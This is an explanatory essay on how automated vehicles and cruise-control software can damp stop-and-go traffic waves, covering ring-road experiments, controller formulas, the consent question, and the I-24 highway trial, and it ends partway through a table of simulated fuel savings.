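# When an automated vehicle may change how other people drive for collective benefit

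## How one car changes the driving of others

An automated vehicle is a car in which software controls the speed and sometimes the steering. Like any car in dense traffic, it affects nearby drivers, who brake when it brakes and close up when it pulls away. The people who write its software set the rules for how it brakes and pulls away, so they can choose how it affects those drivers. Two cases show how much these choices can differ.

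*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments in which 21 or 22 cars drove in single file around a 260-metre circle on a test track. The drivers soon fell into a cycle of surging and braking. In two of the experiments, software then held one car near the average speed of the traffic while a trained driver steered; in the other, a specially trained driver controlled the speed as well. The drivers behind stopped surging and braking. Compared with the period of surging and braking, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent, and throughput, the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, rose by up to 15 per cent.

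The other case is hypothetical. A car on a busy road has to change lanes, but no space in the next lane is long enough. Its software predicts how the driver alongside will respond to each possible move, and picks edging over the line because it predicts that the driver will then brake. The car edges over, and the driver brakes as predicted.

The people on the track were university employees who knew that one car would switch in and out of automatic control. Drivers on a public road are surrounding drivers, meaning people near an automated vehicle who have not consented to its influence. Both cases raise the question of when software may steer the behaviour of people who have not agreed to it, and who decides. Any answer depends on how one car's influence passes to the next.

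### Following the car ahead

Most driving in dense traffic is car-following, in which each driver keeps adjusting to the pace of the car ahead. The gap is the distance from a car's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. The headway is the time the car would take to cover that gap at its current speed, so a gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second is a headway of 1.5 seconds. Many traffic papers call this the time gap. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, put the usual human headway between 1 and 2 seconds.

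Headways matter to everyone on the road because they limit throughput. *Math can help reduce traffic jams* (Herzallah, 2026) gives throughput as the density of cars on the road multiplied by their average speed. Twenty cars per kilometre at 100 km/h make 2,000 cars an hour, while fifty per kilometre at 30 km/h make only 1,500. Adding cars raises throughput up to a point, after which the loss of speed outweighs the extra cars.

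The penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are automated or specially controlled. The track result attracted so much interest because only one car in 22 was controlled, a penetration rate of about 4.5 per cent.

### How a small braking becomes a wave

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment showing that a traffic jam can form without an external cause. They put 22 cars, evenly spaced and moving at the same speed, on a circle 230 metres round with no junctions, narrowings or slow lorries. Within minutes a cluster of slow cars formed and travelled around the circle in the opposite direction to the traffic.

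Herzallah explains how braking grows from one driver to the next. A driver brakes slightly more than necessary. The driver behind reacts a little late, after the gap has shrunk, and has to brake a little harder. The next driver does the same. Meanwhile, cars at the front of the slow patch accelerate away as others arrive at its back, so the patch moves upstream. This is a stop-and-go wave, and drivers hundreds of metres behind the first one to brake may have to stop without learning what started it.

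The same Japanese group then tested how crowded a road must be for such jams to form. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) set up a 314-metre circle in a baseball stadium and ran 19 sessions with between 10 and 40 cars. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars or fewer. Jams appeared with 28 or more, and the clearest of them moved backwards at about 20 km/h, the speed of jams on real expressways. The threshold therefore lay between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, below the roughly 96 in Sugiyama's circle. The threshold is only about 25 cars per kilometre on expressways, where cars travel three times as fast and need about three times the distance between them.

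Density was not the only factor, though. On the first day of the stadium experiment, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not vary more as the circle filled up. Tadaki and colleagues left that day out of the main analysis, apart from the warm-up sessions, but the result is encouraging for anyone hoping to change traffic by changing how a few cars drive.

Engineers have a name for the property that the 22 drivers lacked. A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow from one car to the next. Write $A_i(\omega)$ for the size of the speed swing of car $i$ at frequency $\omega$, and let car $i+1$ be the one directly behind it. Then string stability requires

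$$A_{i+1}(\omega) \le A_i(\omega) \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega.$$

Small violations matter because they compound from car to car. If each driver adds 10 per cent to the speed swing of the car ahead, a dip of 3 km/h becomes a dip of about 20 km/h after twenty cars. Even a car that settles well behind a leader holding a constant speed may pass on a slightly larger swing whenever the leader's speed varies.

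How hard the condition is to meet depends on how drivers respond. In the simplest model that Korbmacher and colleagues discuss, drivers look only at the gap and adjust their speed to it over some adjustment time. The line of cars is string stable if the headway is at least twice that adjustment time. A driver who keeps a 1.5-second headway would have to adjust within 0.75 seconds. The condition is easier to meet if drivers also respond to the speed of the car ahead.

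### Who pays for a closed gap

Suppose a driver in heavy traffic sees the gap ahead open and accelerates to close it. A few seconds later the car ahead slows and the driver has to brake. Accelerating burned some extra fuel and saved almost no time, because a car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time. The greater harm is to the drivers behind, who each now have to brake too. Economists call the harm that one person's choice causes to others an externality.

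A car's effect on a traffic wave reaches only the drivers behind it. According to the magazine Nautilus, a car can no longer affect a wave after passing through it. When a driver weakens a wave, most of the benefit goes to strangers further back, who cannot return the favour and will probably never notice it.

*Emergent Cooperative Driving Strategies for Stop-and-Go Wave Mitigation* (2025) notes that a long headway can absorb a wave, but if every car keeps one, the road carries fewer cars. In *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*, Korbmacher and Tordeux (2026) worked out the best arrangement for a mathematical model of cars on a ring. The smaller the sum of all the headways, the faster the cars can go. In the simplest version of the model, stability requires the sum of the squared headways to reach a threshold. For a given sum, the sum of squares is larger when the headways are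 unequal. Two cars with headways of 1 second each have a sum of 2 and a sum of squares of 2, while headways of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds have the same sum but a sum of squares of 2.5. The best arrangement therefore gives all the spare headway to a single "buffer" car while the others drive as close together as the rules allow.

In simulations of 20 cars, leaving a buffer in front of one car raised the highest stable throughput by more than 40 per cent in one standard model of driving. In another, a buffer more than about five times the normal headway made traffic unstable again, because the other 19 cars had to bunch too tightly. The proof also assumes that those 19 cooperate and that nobody can overtake. Korbmacher and Tordeux concede that a very long gap on a motorway invites cut-ins, which are lane changes by other drivers into the space in front of the car. The buffer driver loses no time on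 a ring, where all the cars go round together, but has to let others take the space on a motorway. Few people would volunteer to do this, which is a large part of the case for having software do it.

### Side effect, smoothing and targeting

Software can influence surrounding drivers as an unplanned side effect. For example, a manufacturer may tune a car for its buyer's comfort and, in doing so, change how much the drivers behind it brake. Some effect is unavoidable because a car has to follow at some headway. Whether any driving style can count as neutral is a question for the argument about consent.

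In deliberate smoothing, engineers choose the car's behaviour for its effect on the traffic behind. According to the 2022 paper *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, automated vehicles may ease congestion by influencing how neighbouring vehicles behave. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes of Interstate 24 near Nashville evened out the speeds around it. Such a car affects whoever happens to be behind it, and those drivers may see the effect as a smoother ride or as a slower car in front.

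Targeted influence is an action that the software chooses because it will make a particular driver do something. When the car edged over the line, for example, the driver's braking was part of the plan, and the manoeuvre would have failed without it.

An automated car may slow by 5 km/h to keep its passengers comfortable, to damp a traffic wave, or to get the driver behind to change lanes. These actions can look identical from the roadside because the difference lies in why the software selected them. Someone who has to approve such a car therefore needs to know its software's objective as well as how the car moves.

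### Cruise control already does this

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which is already on sale, influences other drivers without being designed to. It holds a speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a chosen headway behind the car in front. Early simulations suggested it could bring large benefits. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues review, suitable controllers in 20 per cent of cars almost completely eliminated congestion.

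Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found that none of the seven was string stable at either the shortest or the longest headway setting. They then lined up seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph, using the shortest setting, and had the leader slow down by 6 mph. By the last car, the slowdown had grown to 25 mph. That car fell below the minimum speed at which its cruise control works, and the system returned control to the driver.

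Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars could still shrink some disturbances. But the general finding of string instability has held up in tests on tracks and public roads. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. Tests of five cars in Sweden measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. If the twofold rule applies, even the quickest of those cars would need a headway of 3.4 seconds, while the international standard for ACC recommends 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

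*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) argues that human drivers are much better. Its main evidence is an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file along a straight road in Hefei, China. It also uses trajectories from two Californian freeways, recordings of 22 production cars with ACC, and 109 runs by 11 drivers who each followed the same programmed leader.

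Each human driver varied their headway from moment to moment, and the range changed with speed. Above a turning point, which lay between about 14 and 34 km/h depending on the driver, the longest gaps grew much faster with speed than they did below it. The ACC cars kept a nearly constant headway at all speeds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the occasional long gap lets a driver absorb a slowdown without braking hard, so that errors die out before they can combine into a wave.

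No recording exists of a line of 25 cars using adaptive cruise control, so the fuel comparison used a simulated one. The simulation used a single set of controller settings, based on measurements by Gunter's group, and took the lead car's speeds from four of the runs with human drivers.

| Scenario | Mean speed, human / ACC (km/h) | Time below 5 km/h, human / ACC | Fuel, human / ACC (litres per 100 km) | Increase in fuel |
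|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 28.1 / 28.4 | 0.3% / 35.5% | 6.1 / 28.5 | 370.4% |
| Mild disturbance | 28.7 / 29.6 | 8.6% / 40.5% | 6.3 / 31.1 | 395.5% |
| Strong disturbance | 44.5 / 44.7 | 15.2% / 36.0% | 7.4 / 32.0 | 330.7% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 12.9 / 13.4 | 10.2% / 43.8% | 8.2 / 22.1 | 168.5% |

The average speeds barely differ. Almost all the extra fuel goes into accelerating again after each slowdown.

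There are good reasons not to apply these startling numbers to real roads. Zhou and colleagues say that the results describe one calibrated system and are not a forecast for ACC in general. In three of the four scenarios, the simulated cars typically accelerate or brake at between 6 and 8.5 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop and more than any passenger would tolerate. Gunter and colleagues also tested their seven cars only above 25 mph (about 40 km/h), whereas three of the scenarios average less than 30 km/h, speeds at which four of the seven models would have switched their cruise control off.

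The evidence about human drivers is also weaker than the title suggests. Twelve years earlier, in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) described what appears to be the same 25-car experiment and reported that the speed swings grew towards the back of the line. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some of the rear cars stopped completely. Korbmacher and Tordeux cite that report as evidence that human traffic is string unstable.

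The two accounts can be reconciled. Jiang and colleagues found that, except behind a slow leader, the swings grew by less and less from car to car, while conventional driving models predicted that they would grow by more and more. When they let the simulated drivers' preferred headway vary randomly over time between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, one of the models closely matched the experiment. Variability therefore seems to restrain the growth of a wave, though it did not stop these drivers from creating one. Gunter's group had left open whether production ACC might amplify disturbances less than people do. The Hefei comparison suggests that ACC amplifies them more, but it covered only one simulated controller, mostly at speeds where many production systems do not operate.

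## How a single car damps a traffic wave

A car damps a wave if its own speed varies less than the speed of the car ahead. The simplest way to do this is to drive at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front spends 10 seconds at 10 metres per second, then 10 seconds at 4, and keeps alternating. If the next driver copies it, that driver and everyone behind have to accelerate and brake in every cycle. Holding a steady 7 metres per second instead covers the same 140 metres in the same 20 seconds. The gap grows by 30 metres while the leader is fast and shrinks by 30 metres while the leader is slow, and the next driver back follows a car moving at a steady speed.

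It is hard to know the average speed. If the driver goes slightly slower than average, the gap keeps growing, but if they go slightly faster, it eventually closes and they have to brake along with everyone else. Longer waves also need more room. If each fast and slow spell lasted 20 seconds, the gap would vary by 60 metres.

### Jam-absorbing driving

The idea is older than automated cars. In *A Cure For Traffic Jams* (1998), William Beaty recalls driving through stop-and-go waves on a Seattle highway at rush hour and holding the average speed instead of rushing up to each stop. Beaty let a huge gap open ahead and tried to reach each patch of stopped cars just as the last of them moved off. The gap felt strange, but Beaty was sure that nobody else was making faster progress. The account describes the method well, but one driver's recollection cannot show that the waves behind shrank.

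*A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) credits Beaty's website with introducing the idea and dates the first rigorous analysis to 2013. Researchers now call it jam-absorption driving and sum it up as "slow-in, fast-out". *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (Suzuki, Tokumitsu and Nishi, 2025) describes how it works. In the slow-in, one driver who is still some way behind the wave stops following the car ahead and slows to a chosen lower speed. No new cars reach the back of the jam while cars keep leaving at the front, so the jam shrinks until it disappears. In the fast-out, the driver then speeds up and goes back to ordinary following.

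Stern and colleagues mention an early test of the rule with five cars on a closed course. The first car slowed as if passing through a jam and then sped up again. The third car had left a large gap in advance and kept its cruising speed.

The drawback of slowing down early is that everyone behind the absorbing car has to slow down as well. They bunch up, which makes a new wave, known as a secondary wave, more likely. Dutch engineers tried a similar method on the A12 motorway, lowering the speed limit on electronic signs to reduce the flow of traffic into jams. According to Suzuki and colleagues, secondary waves appeared in 7 to 33 per cent of the interventions.

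Suzuki and colleagues simulated a remedy for secondary waves in a line of 2,000 cars. One absorbing car slowed from 22 to about 15.5 metres per second, five automated cars further back lengthened their headways, and the secondary waves disappeared. Total fuel use fell by 109 kg compared with using the absorbing car alone, but total travel time rose by 49.3 hours, or about a minute and a half per car. When the five cars later returned to their normal headways, total travel time fell by 27.1 hours, but the traffic as a whole burned an extra 113 kg of fuel, more than the 109 kg saved.

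He and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the absorbing driver may only hasten the end of a jam that would have cleared anyway. The 2013 analysis found that jam absorption works only if cars arrive at a lower rate than the road can carry, and in those conditions the wave would eventually shrink without help.

Jam absorption also remains far from practical use, according to *Transforming Policy-Car Swerving for Mitigating Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (He, 2026). Most proposals assume complete information about the traffic and an automated car ready in the right place. The paper offers a version that needs only one patrol car and two roadside detectors, inspired by footage of a Californian police car weaving across every lane of a freeway to control the traffic behind it. In simulation, the method removed an isolated wave without setting off another. But if the patrol car goes too slowly,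 the traffic behind it becomes unstable, and the speed at which that happens is very hard to measure on a real road.

Jam absorption is a planned manoeuvre against a wave that someone has already detected. The controlled car in the ring test needed no advance warning of a wave, because it smoothed traffic the whole time its controller, the software that sets its speed, was on.

### FollowerStopper

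Stern and colleagues' first controller, FollowerStopper, resembles ordinary cruise control with an added rule for slowing down. An operator enters a desired speed, $U$, and the car drives at that speed whenever the gap ahead is long enough. If the gap is too short, the software commands a lower speed.

How long the gap must be depends on how fast it is closing. Let $g$ be the gap, and let $\Delta v$ be the speed of the car ahead minus the speed of the controlled car, so that $\Delta v$ is negative when the gap is shrinking. Three boundaries, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, divide the possible gaps into regions:

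$$b_k = c_k + \frac{\left(\min(\Delta v,\,0)\right)^2}{2d_k}, \quad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

The fraction is how much the gap shrinks while the controlled car brakes at a steady rate $d_k$ to lose its excess speed. The term before it, $c_k$, is the gap that remains. Stern and colleagues set $c_k$ to 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and $d_k$ to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second squared.

Now let $v$ be the speed of the car ahead, or $U$ if that is lower. The commanded speed is

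$$v^{\text{cmd}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \le b_1 \\[4pt] v\,\dfrac{g - b_1}{b_2 - b_1} & \text{if } b_1 < g \le b_2 \\[8pt] v + (U - v)\,\dfrac{g - b_2}{b_3 - b_2} & \text{if } b_2 < g \le b_3 \\[8pt] U & \text{if } g > b_3. \end{cases}$$

The commanded speed is zero when the gap is at or below the first boundary. It rises to the speed of the car ahead as the gap grows to the second boundary, then to the desired speed as the gap grows to the third. Beyond the third boundary, the car ahead has no effect on the commanded speed.

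Suppose the desired speed is 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). The controlled car is doing 7 when it comes up behind a car doing 4, and the gap is 12 metres. Then $\Delta v = -3$, and the boundaries are

$$4.5 + \tfrac{9}{3} = 7.5, \qquad 5.25 + \tfrac{9}{2} = 9.75, \qquad 6 + \tfrac{9}{1} = 15 \text{ metres}.$$

The gap lies between the second and the third, so the commanded speed is

$$4 + (7.5 - 4) \times \frac{12 - 9.75}{15 - 9.75} = 5.5 \text{ metres per second}.$$

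The car brakes towards 5.5 metres per second, still faster than the car ahead. If the car ahead then speeds up to 7 metres per second, the gap stops shrinking and the boundaries drop to 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres. The 12-metre gap now exceeds all three, so the commanded speed returns to 7.5 metres per second. The car ahead slowed to 4 metres per second, but the driver behind the controlled car saw a much smaller drop in speed. If the car ahead had stayed at 4, the gap would have kept shrinking and the controlled car would have had to slow to 4 as well.

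The result therefore depends heavily on the desired speed. McClain and Bhadani (2025), in *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, simulated ten cars on a 100-metre ring where traffic could flow evenly at 5 metres per second. The FollowerStopper car had a desired speed of 4.75 metres per second and settled at a longer gap than even spacing would have given it. No significant wave formed, even when the simulated drivers reacted half a second late. Without the controlled car, that delay made waves appear sooner. The controller was running from the start, though, so the simulation tested whether it could prevent a wave, whereas the cars in the ring test had to remove an existing one.

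The original FollowerStopper is also unsuitable for motorways, because its boundaries depend on the difference between the two cars' speeds but not on how fast both are going. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), any gap above 6 metres counts as long enough, which is a headway of only 0.2 seconds.

Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, noted that nobody had physically tested the controller above 8 metres per second. They calculated whether a car using it could always avoid hitting the car ahead, given limits on how hard each could brake and accelerate. It could in every situation their driver had met in more than 1,100 miles of recorded driving. But in simulations it followed much more closely than the human driver had. It also could not always keep a headway of at least 0.4 seconds, the shortest in the recordings, and they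 concluded that it was not safe enough to deploy.

To fix this, they added the car's own speed, multiplied by 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 seconds respectively, to the three boundaries. At 30 metres per second, this lengthens them by 12, 36 and 54 metres. The controller therefore needs far more space on a motorway than it did on the ring.

### Estimating the average from the car's own speed

FollowerStopper depends on someone outside the car to supply the right speed. The second controller in the ring test, which Stern and colleagues call a PI controller with saturation, needs no outside help. It takes $U$ to be the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly the time the car needed for one lap. It then adjusts that average for the gap:

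$$v^{\text{target}} = U + 1 \text{ m/s} \times \frac{g - 7}{30 - 7},$$

where the gap $g$ is in metres and the fraction cannot go below 0 or above 1. With a gap of 7 metres or less, the target is simply the average. With a gap of 30 metres or more, it is 1 metre per second faster, so that the car catches up.

When the gap is comfortable, the software approaches the target gradually, setting each new command halfway between the target and the previous command. As the gap closes to a safety distance of at least 4 metres, the software gives more weight to the speed of the car ahead, until the controlled car matches that speed.

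In the worked example, if the car's recent average speed were 7 metres per second, the second controller's target would be about 7.2. The car would stay near its present speed, whereas FollowerStopper would already be braking towards 5.5. The second controller lets the gap shrink further before it responds.

The controller's weakness is that it averages only the car's own past speeds. If the car has been held up, its target speed falls too, and only the catch-up term raises it again. One lap of a ring gives a fair sample of all the traffic, but an ordinary road has no laps, so an engineer would have to choose the averaging period some other way.

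### The three experiments

Stern and colleagues report one run of each method. Experiment A used FollowerStopper with 21 cars, Experiment B used a trained human driver with 21 cars, and Experiment C used the averaging controller with 22 cars. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as they would in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that these drivers would not smooth out the waves themselves.

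A camera in the centre tracked every car, and a logger in each car recorded its fuel use. The researchers judged that a wave had begun when the standard deviation of the cars' speeds, a measure of their spread, passed 2.5 metres per second. They let the unsteady traffic continue for at least 45 seconds before starting to control it.

The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars over the whole period, and only unusually sharp decelerations count as braking.

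| Measure | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained driver | C: averaging controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 → 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 → 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28.1%) |
| Braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 → 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 → 2.47 (−74.4%) |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−2.5%) |

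The impressive figures for Experiment A come from a single period of 55 seconds. The operators tried several desired speeds during the run, and the results varied a good deal:

| Period in Experiment A | Length (s) | Speed variation (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Braking (events per car per km) | Throughput (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wave | 79 | 1.87 | 18.8 | 1.66 | 1,809 |
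| Wave, no control | 47 | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Desired speed 6.5 m/s | 96 | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Desired speed 7.0 m/s | 70 | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Desired speed 7.5 m/s | 55 | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Desired speed 8.0 m/s | 68 | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Desired speed 7.5 m/s again | 48 | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Control switched off | 104 | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

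With a desired speed of 7.5 metres per second, the controlled car almost exactly matched the traffic and hardly ever had to slow down. Setting the desired speed half a metre per second too high, at 8, undid much of the benefit. The traffic couldn't go that fast, so the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and braking, and the wave came back. The average speed of all the cars, calculated from the throughput and the fixed number of cars on the ring, fell from about 7.2 to 6.7 metres per second.

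In Experiment B, the controlled car's driver was one of the researchers and had practised extensively beforehand. The driver was told to average 14 miles per hour, and later 16, unless safety required a lower speed. An observer outside the car calculated these speeds from the traffic's previous lap. Variation in speed, fuel use and braking all fell, though by less than in the best period of Experiment A. When the driver went back to closing gaps, fuel use rose to 21.6 litres per 100 km and braking to 9.43 events per kilometre, almost exactly their levels before the intervention. This reversal is good evidence that the driving style caused the improvement. It also shows that a human driver can damp a wave without automation, given practice and a reliable figure for the average speed.

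Experiment C came closest to testing a car that could work without outside help, but its results were more mixed. The controller removed the first wave, then damped a second one that formed while it was running. The car was also holding the traffic back slightly, which accounts for the 2.5 per cent fall in throughput. Compared with the smooth traffic before any wave appeared, throughput was about 21 per cent lower, at 1,711 cars per hour instead of 2,160. The run ended with the controller still on, so there is no reversal to compare with Experiment B's.

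The evidence for throughput gains in the other two runs is weaker than the evidence for savings in fuel and braking. In Experiment A, throughput was highest after the researchers switched the controller off. In Experiment B, it was also higher after control ended than during the first wave. The drivers may have gone faster as each run went on, in which case control did not cause all of the increase.

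### What a ring cannot test

The track had one lane, so the controlled car could leave as much space as it needed without another driver moving into it. Stern and colleagues point out that the car in Experiment A did not keep a large gap once it had damped the wave. But it needs the gap while the wave is still there, which is when impatient drivers on a motorway would be most tempted to change lanes.

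The university employees who drove the cars were not typical drivers either. They had safe-driving training, and their instructions to close gaps kept them from driving as cautiously as the drivers who had kept traffic steady on the first day of the Japanese stadium experiment. This made it easier to isolate the effect of the controlled car, but it may also have made the waves worse, and the savings larger, than they would be among drivers given no instructions.

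To limit fatigue, the researchers kept each run to 7 to 10 minutes. The longest stretch under a single setting, in Experiment C, lasted a little over three minutes. That is long enough to see a wave fade, but too short to learn much about whether drivers would grow used to the controlled car, lose patience with it or start to drive differently around it.

The shape of the track also matters. On a ring, the first car follows the last, so whatever the controlled car does to the traffic behind it eventually reaches it from the front. An ordinary road has no such loop. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (Molnár, Hopka and colleagues, 2022) notes that a car responding only to the traffic ahead influences the drivers behind without receiving any information about them. The paper proposes restoring the loop by radio. A car further back transmits its speed, and the automated car responds to both that speed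 and the speed of the car in front. In the paper's single-lane simulation, one automated car linked to the last car in the line was enough to make that last car slow down less than the first.

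## What the highway trials measured

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with Nissan, Toyota and General Motors, sent 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The trial, called the MegaVanderTest, was meant to find out whether wave damping works on a public road. The published results support a more modest conclusion than the prediction Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, made in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). He predicted that the cars would not eliminate congestion but would significantly cut fuel use, and that every vehicle on the road would benefit.

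### A hundred cars in the rush hour

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial worked. The consortium hired more than 150 drivers and trained them to keep to an assigned lane and to switch on the experimental cruise control there. The cars began leaving a parking lot at 6 a.m., so that all 100 would be out by 7.30, and then drove loops for two hours. The researchers split the cars between two overlapping routes, because a single loop might have caused a queue at one exit that spilled back onto the motorway. The fleet covered 22,752 miles over the five days.

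Interstate 24 carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so the 100 cars were a small share of the traffic. Hayat and colleagues put the expected penetration rate at 1 to 3 per cent. Lee and colleagues report that the controllers were on for 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday 16 November and 78 per cent on Thursday, when the drivers were more comfortable with the system and traffic information reached the cars more reliably. If 1 to 3 per cent of the vehicles belonged to the fleet, then on average about 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of vehicles had their controllers on during Wednesday's test, and 0.8 to 2.3 per cent during Thursday's.

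The trial coincided with the launch of I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile stretch of the interstate with 276 cameras on tall roadside poles. Software finds each vehicle in the video, follows it from camera to camera and joins the fragments into one record of its movement. The researchers could therefore study all the traffic on that stretch as well as their own cars.

The cameras recorded movement but not fuel, so the researchers had to calculate fuel use. Lee and colleagues treat the rate at which a vehicle burns fuel as a sum of four terms:

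$$\text{fuel rate} = k_0 + k_1 a + k_2 \hat{a}^2 + k_3 \theta.$$

Here $a$ is acceleration and $\theta$ is the slope of the road. The values of $k_0$ to $k_3$ depend on the vehicle's speed and type. The term $\hat{a}$ equals $a$, except that it cannot fall below a set level in hard braking. If the sum is below a minimum rate, the minimum applies. If a car slows and then returns to its original speed, the positive and negative values of $k_1 a$ cancel out. The squared term can only add fuel, so a journey with larger swings in speed uses more. On level roads, the formula came within 4 per cent of a more detailed computer model. This comparison was between two models, so the uncertainty in real traffic may be larger.

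### A planner on a server and a controller in each car

A program called the Speed Planner, which ran on a central server, set target speeds for each lane and stretch of road. Software in each car then decided how to follow them.

The planner combined two kinds of data. INRIX, a commercial traffic service, supplied average speeds every minute for segments of about half a mile, but the figures were roughly three minutes old and covered all lanes together. The controlled cars reported their own speeds and positions every second, which gave fresh figures for particular lanes. At each update, the planner estimated current speeds from the delayed data and corrected the estimate wherever a controlled car had just been. It then set the target at each point $x$ to the average speed over the next stretch of road, of length $w$:

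$$v^{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{1}{w}\int_x^{x+w} v(s)\,ds.$$

Suppose $w$ is one kilometre, and traffic is moving at 20 metres per second in the first half and 10 in the second. The target is 15 metres per second, so the car slows down early, lets a gap open and brakes less when it reaches the slow traffic. This resembles the slow-in phase of jam-absorption driving. Where the planner detected a fixed bottleneck, it also set lower speeds upstream to help more vehicles get through.

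Delays in the traffic data are a serious problem. Jams on expressways move backwards at about 20 km/h, so a wave travels a kilometre in three minutes. Lee and colleagues cite data delays of up to ten minutes in some cases. If the planner predicted poorly, a car could slow down for a wave that had already passed it.

### The learned controller

The team trained the controller for most of the cars by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program over many simulated attempts so that its actions earn a higher score. On 97 of the 100 cars, the controller received five inputs:

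- the car's own speed
- the planner's target speed
- the current speed setting of the car's adaptive cruise control
- its current gap setting
- a yes-or-no signal for whether the car had detected a vehicle ahead, usually within about 80 metres.

It did not receive that vehicle's distance or speed because the team could not get those readings from every car model.

The controller chose a speed setting for the factory-fitted cruise control and one of three gap settings, which correspond to headways of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A small computer then entered these settings by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. Fixed rules kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The legal limit was 70 mph.

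During training, the score at each moment was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\left(v_t - v_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4 I_t.$$

The first penalty discourages hard acceleration and braking, and the second discourages departures from the planner's target speed. The third is the average fuel use, $E$, of $n$ simulated vehicles. The fourth applies when the gap is too short or too long, in which case $I_t$ is 1 rather than 0. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ weight the four penalties.

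This formula is an objective function, meaning that it scores possible actions and the software tries to maximise the score. It includes fuel use but has no term for the time that surrounding drivers lose. Their delay affects the score only indirectly, through the target speed and the limits on the gap.

The training data came from an instrumented car that had recorded its speed on repeated drives along the same interstate. The team mainly used 60 westbound recordings totaling 8.8 hours. In the simulation, a lead vehicle replays one of these recordings, the controlled car follows it, and a line of simulated human drivers follows the controlled car.

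Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe a related controller in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It commands acceleration directly and also receives the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. They trained it on random 50-second pieces of four recordings with pronounced waves, with 24 simulated drivers behind the controlled car. The fuel term in its score covered the controlled car and all 24 followers.

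The two versions prevent collisions in different ways. On the 97 cars, the factory cruise control still managed the distance to the car ahead, whatever settings the learned controller chose. The version that commands acceleration needs its own override, which calculates how soon the car would hit the one ahead if it were travelling about 13 per cent plus 1 metre per second faster than it is. If that time is 6 seconds or less, the override replaces the learned controller's command and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the overstated speed is 35, so the override brakes once the gap falls to 30 metres. Another rule makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds both 120 metres and a 6-second headway.

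### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller on six further recordings, with 200 vehicles in the line. They report fuel savings of over 15 per cent on recordings with many waves when 4 per cent of the vehicles used the controller. These savings are gains in miles per gallon, which are always larger in percentage terms than the matching cuts in fuel use. The last column of the table converts them to cuts in fuel use.

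| Recording | Gain in miles per gallon, no lane changes | Gain in miles per gallon, with lane changes | Fuel saved, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
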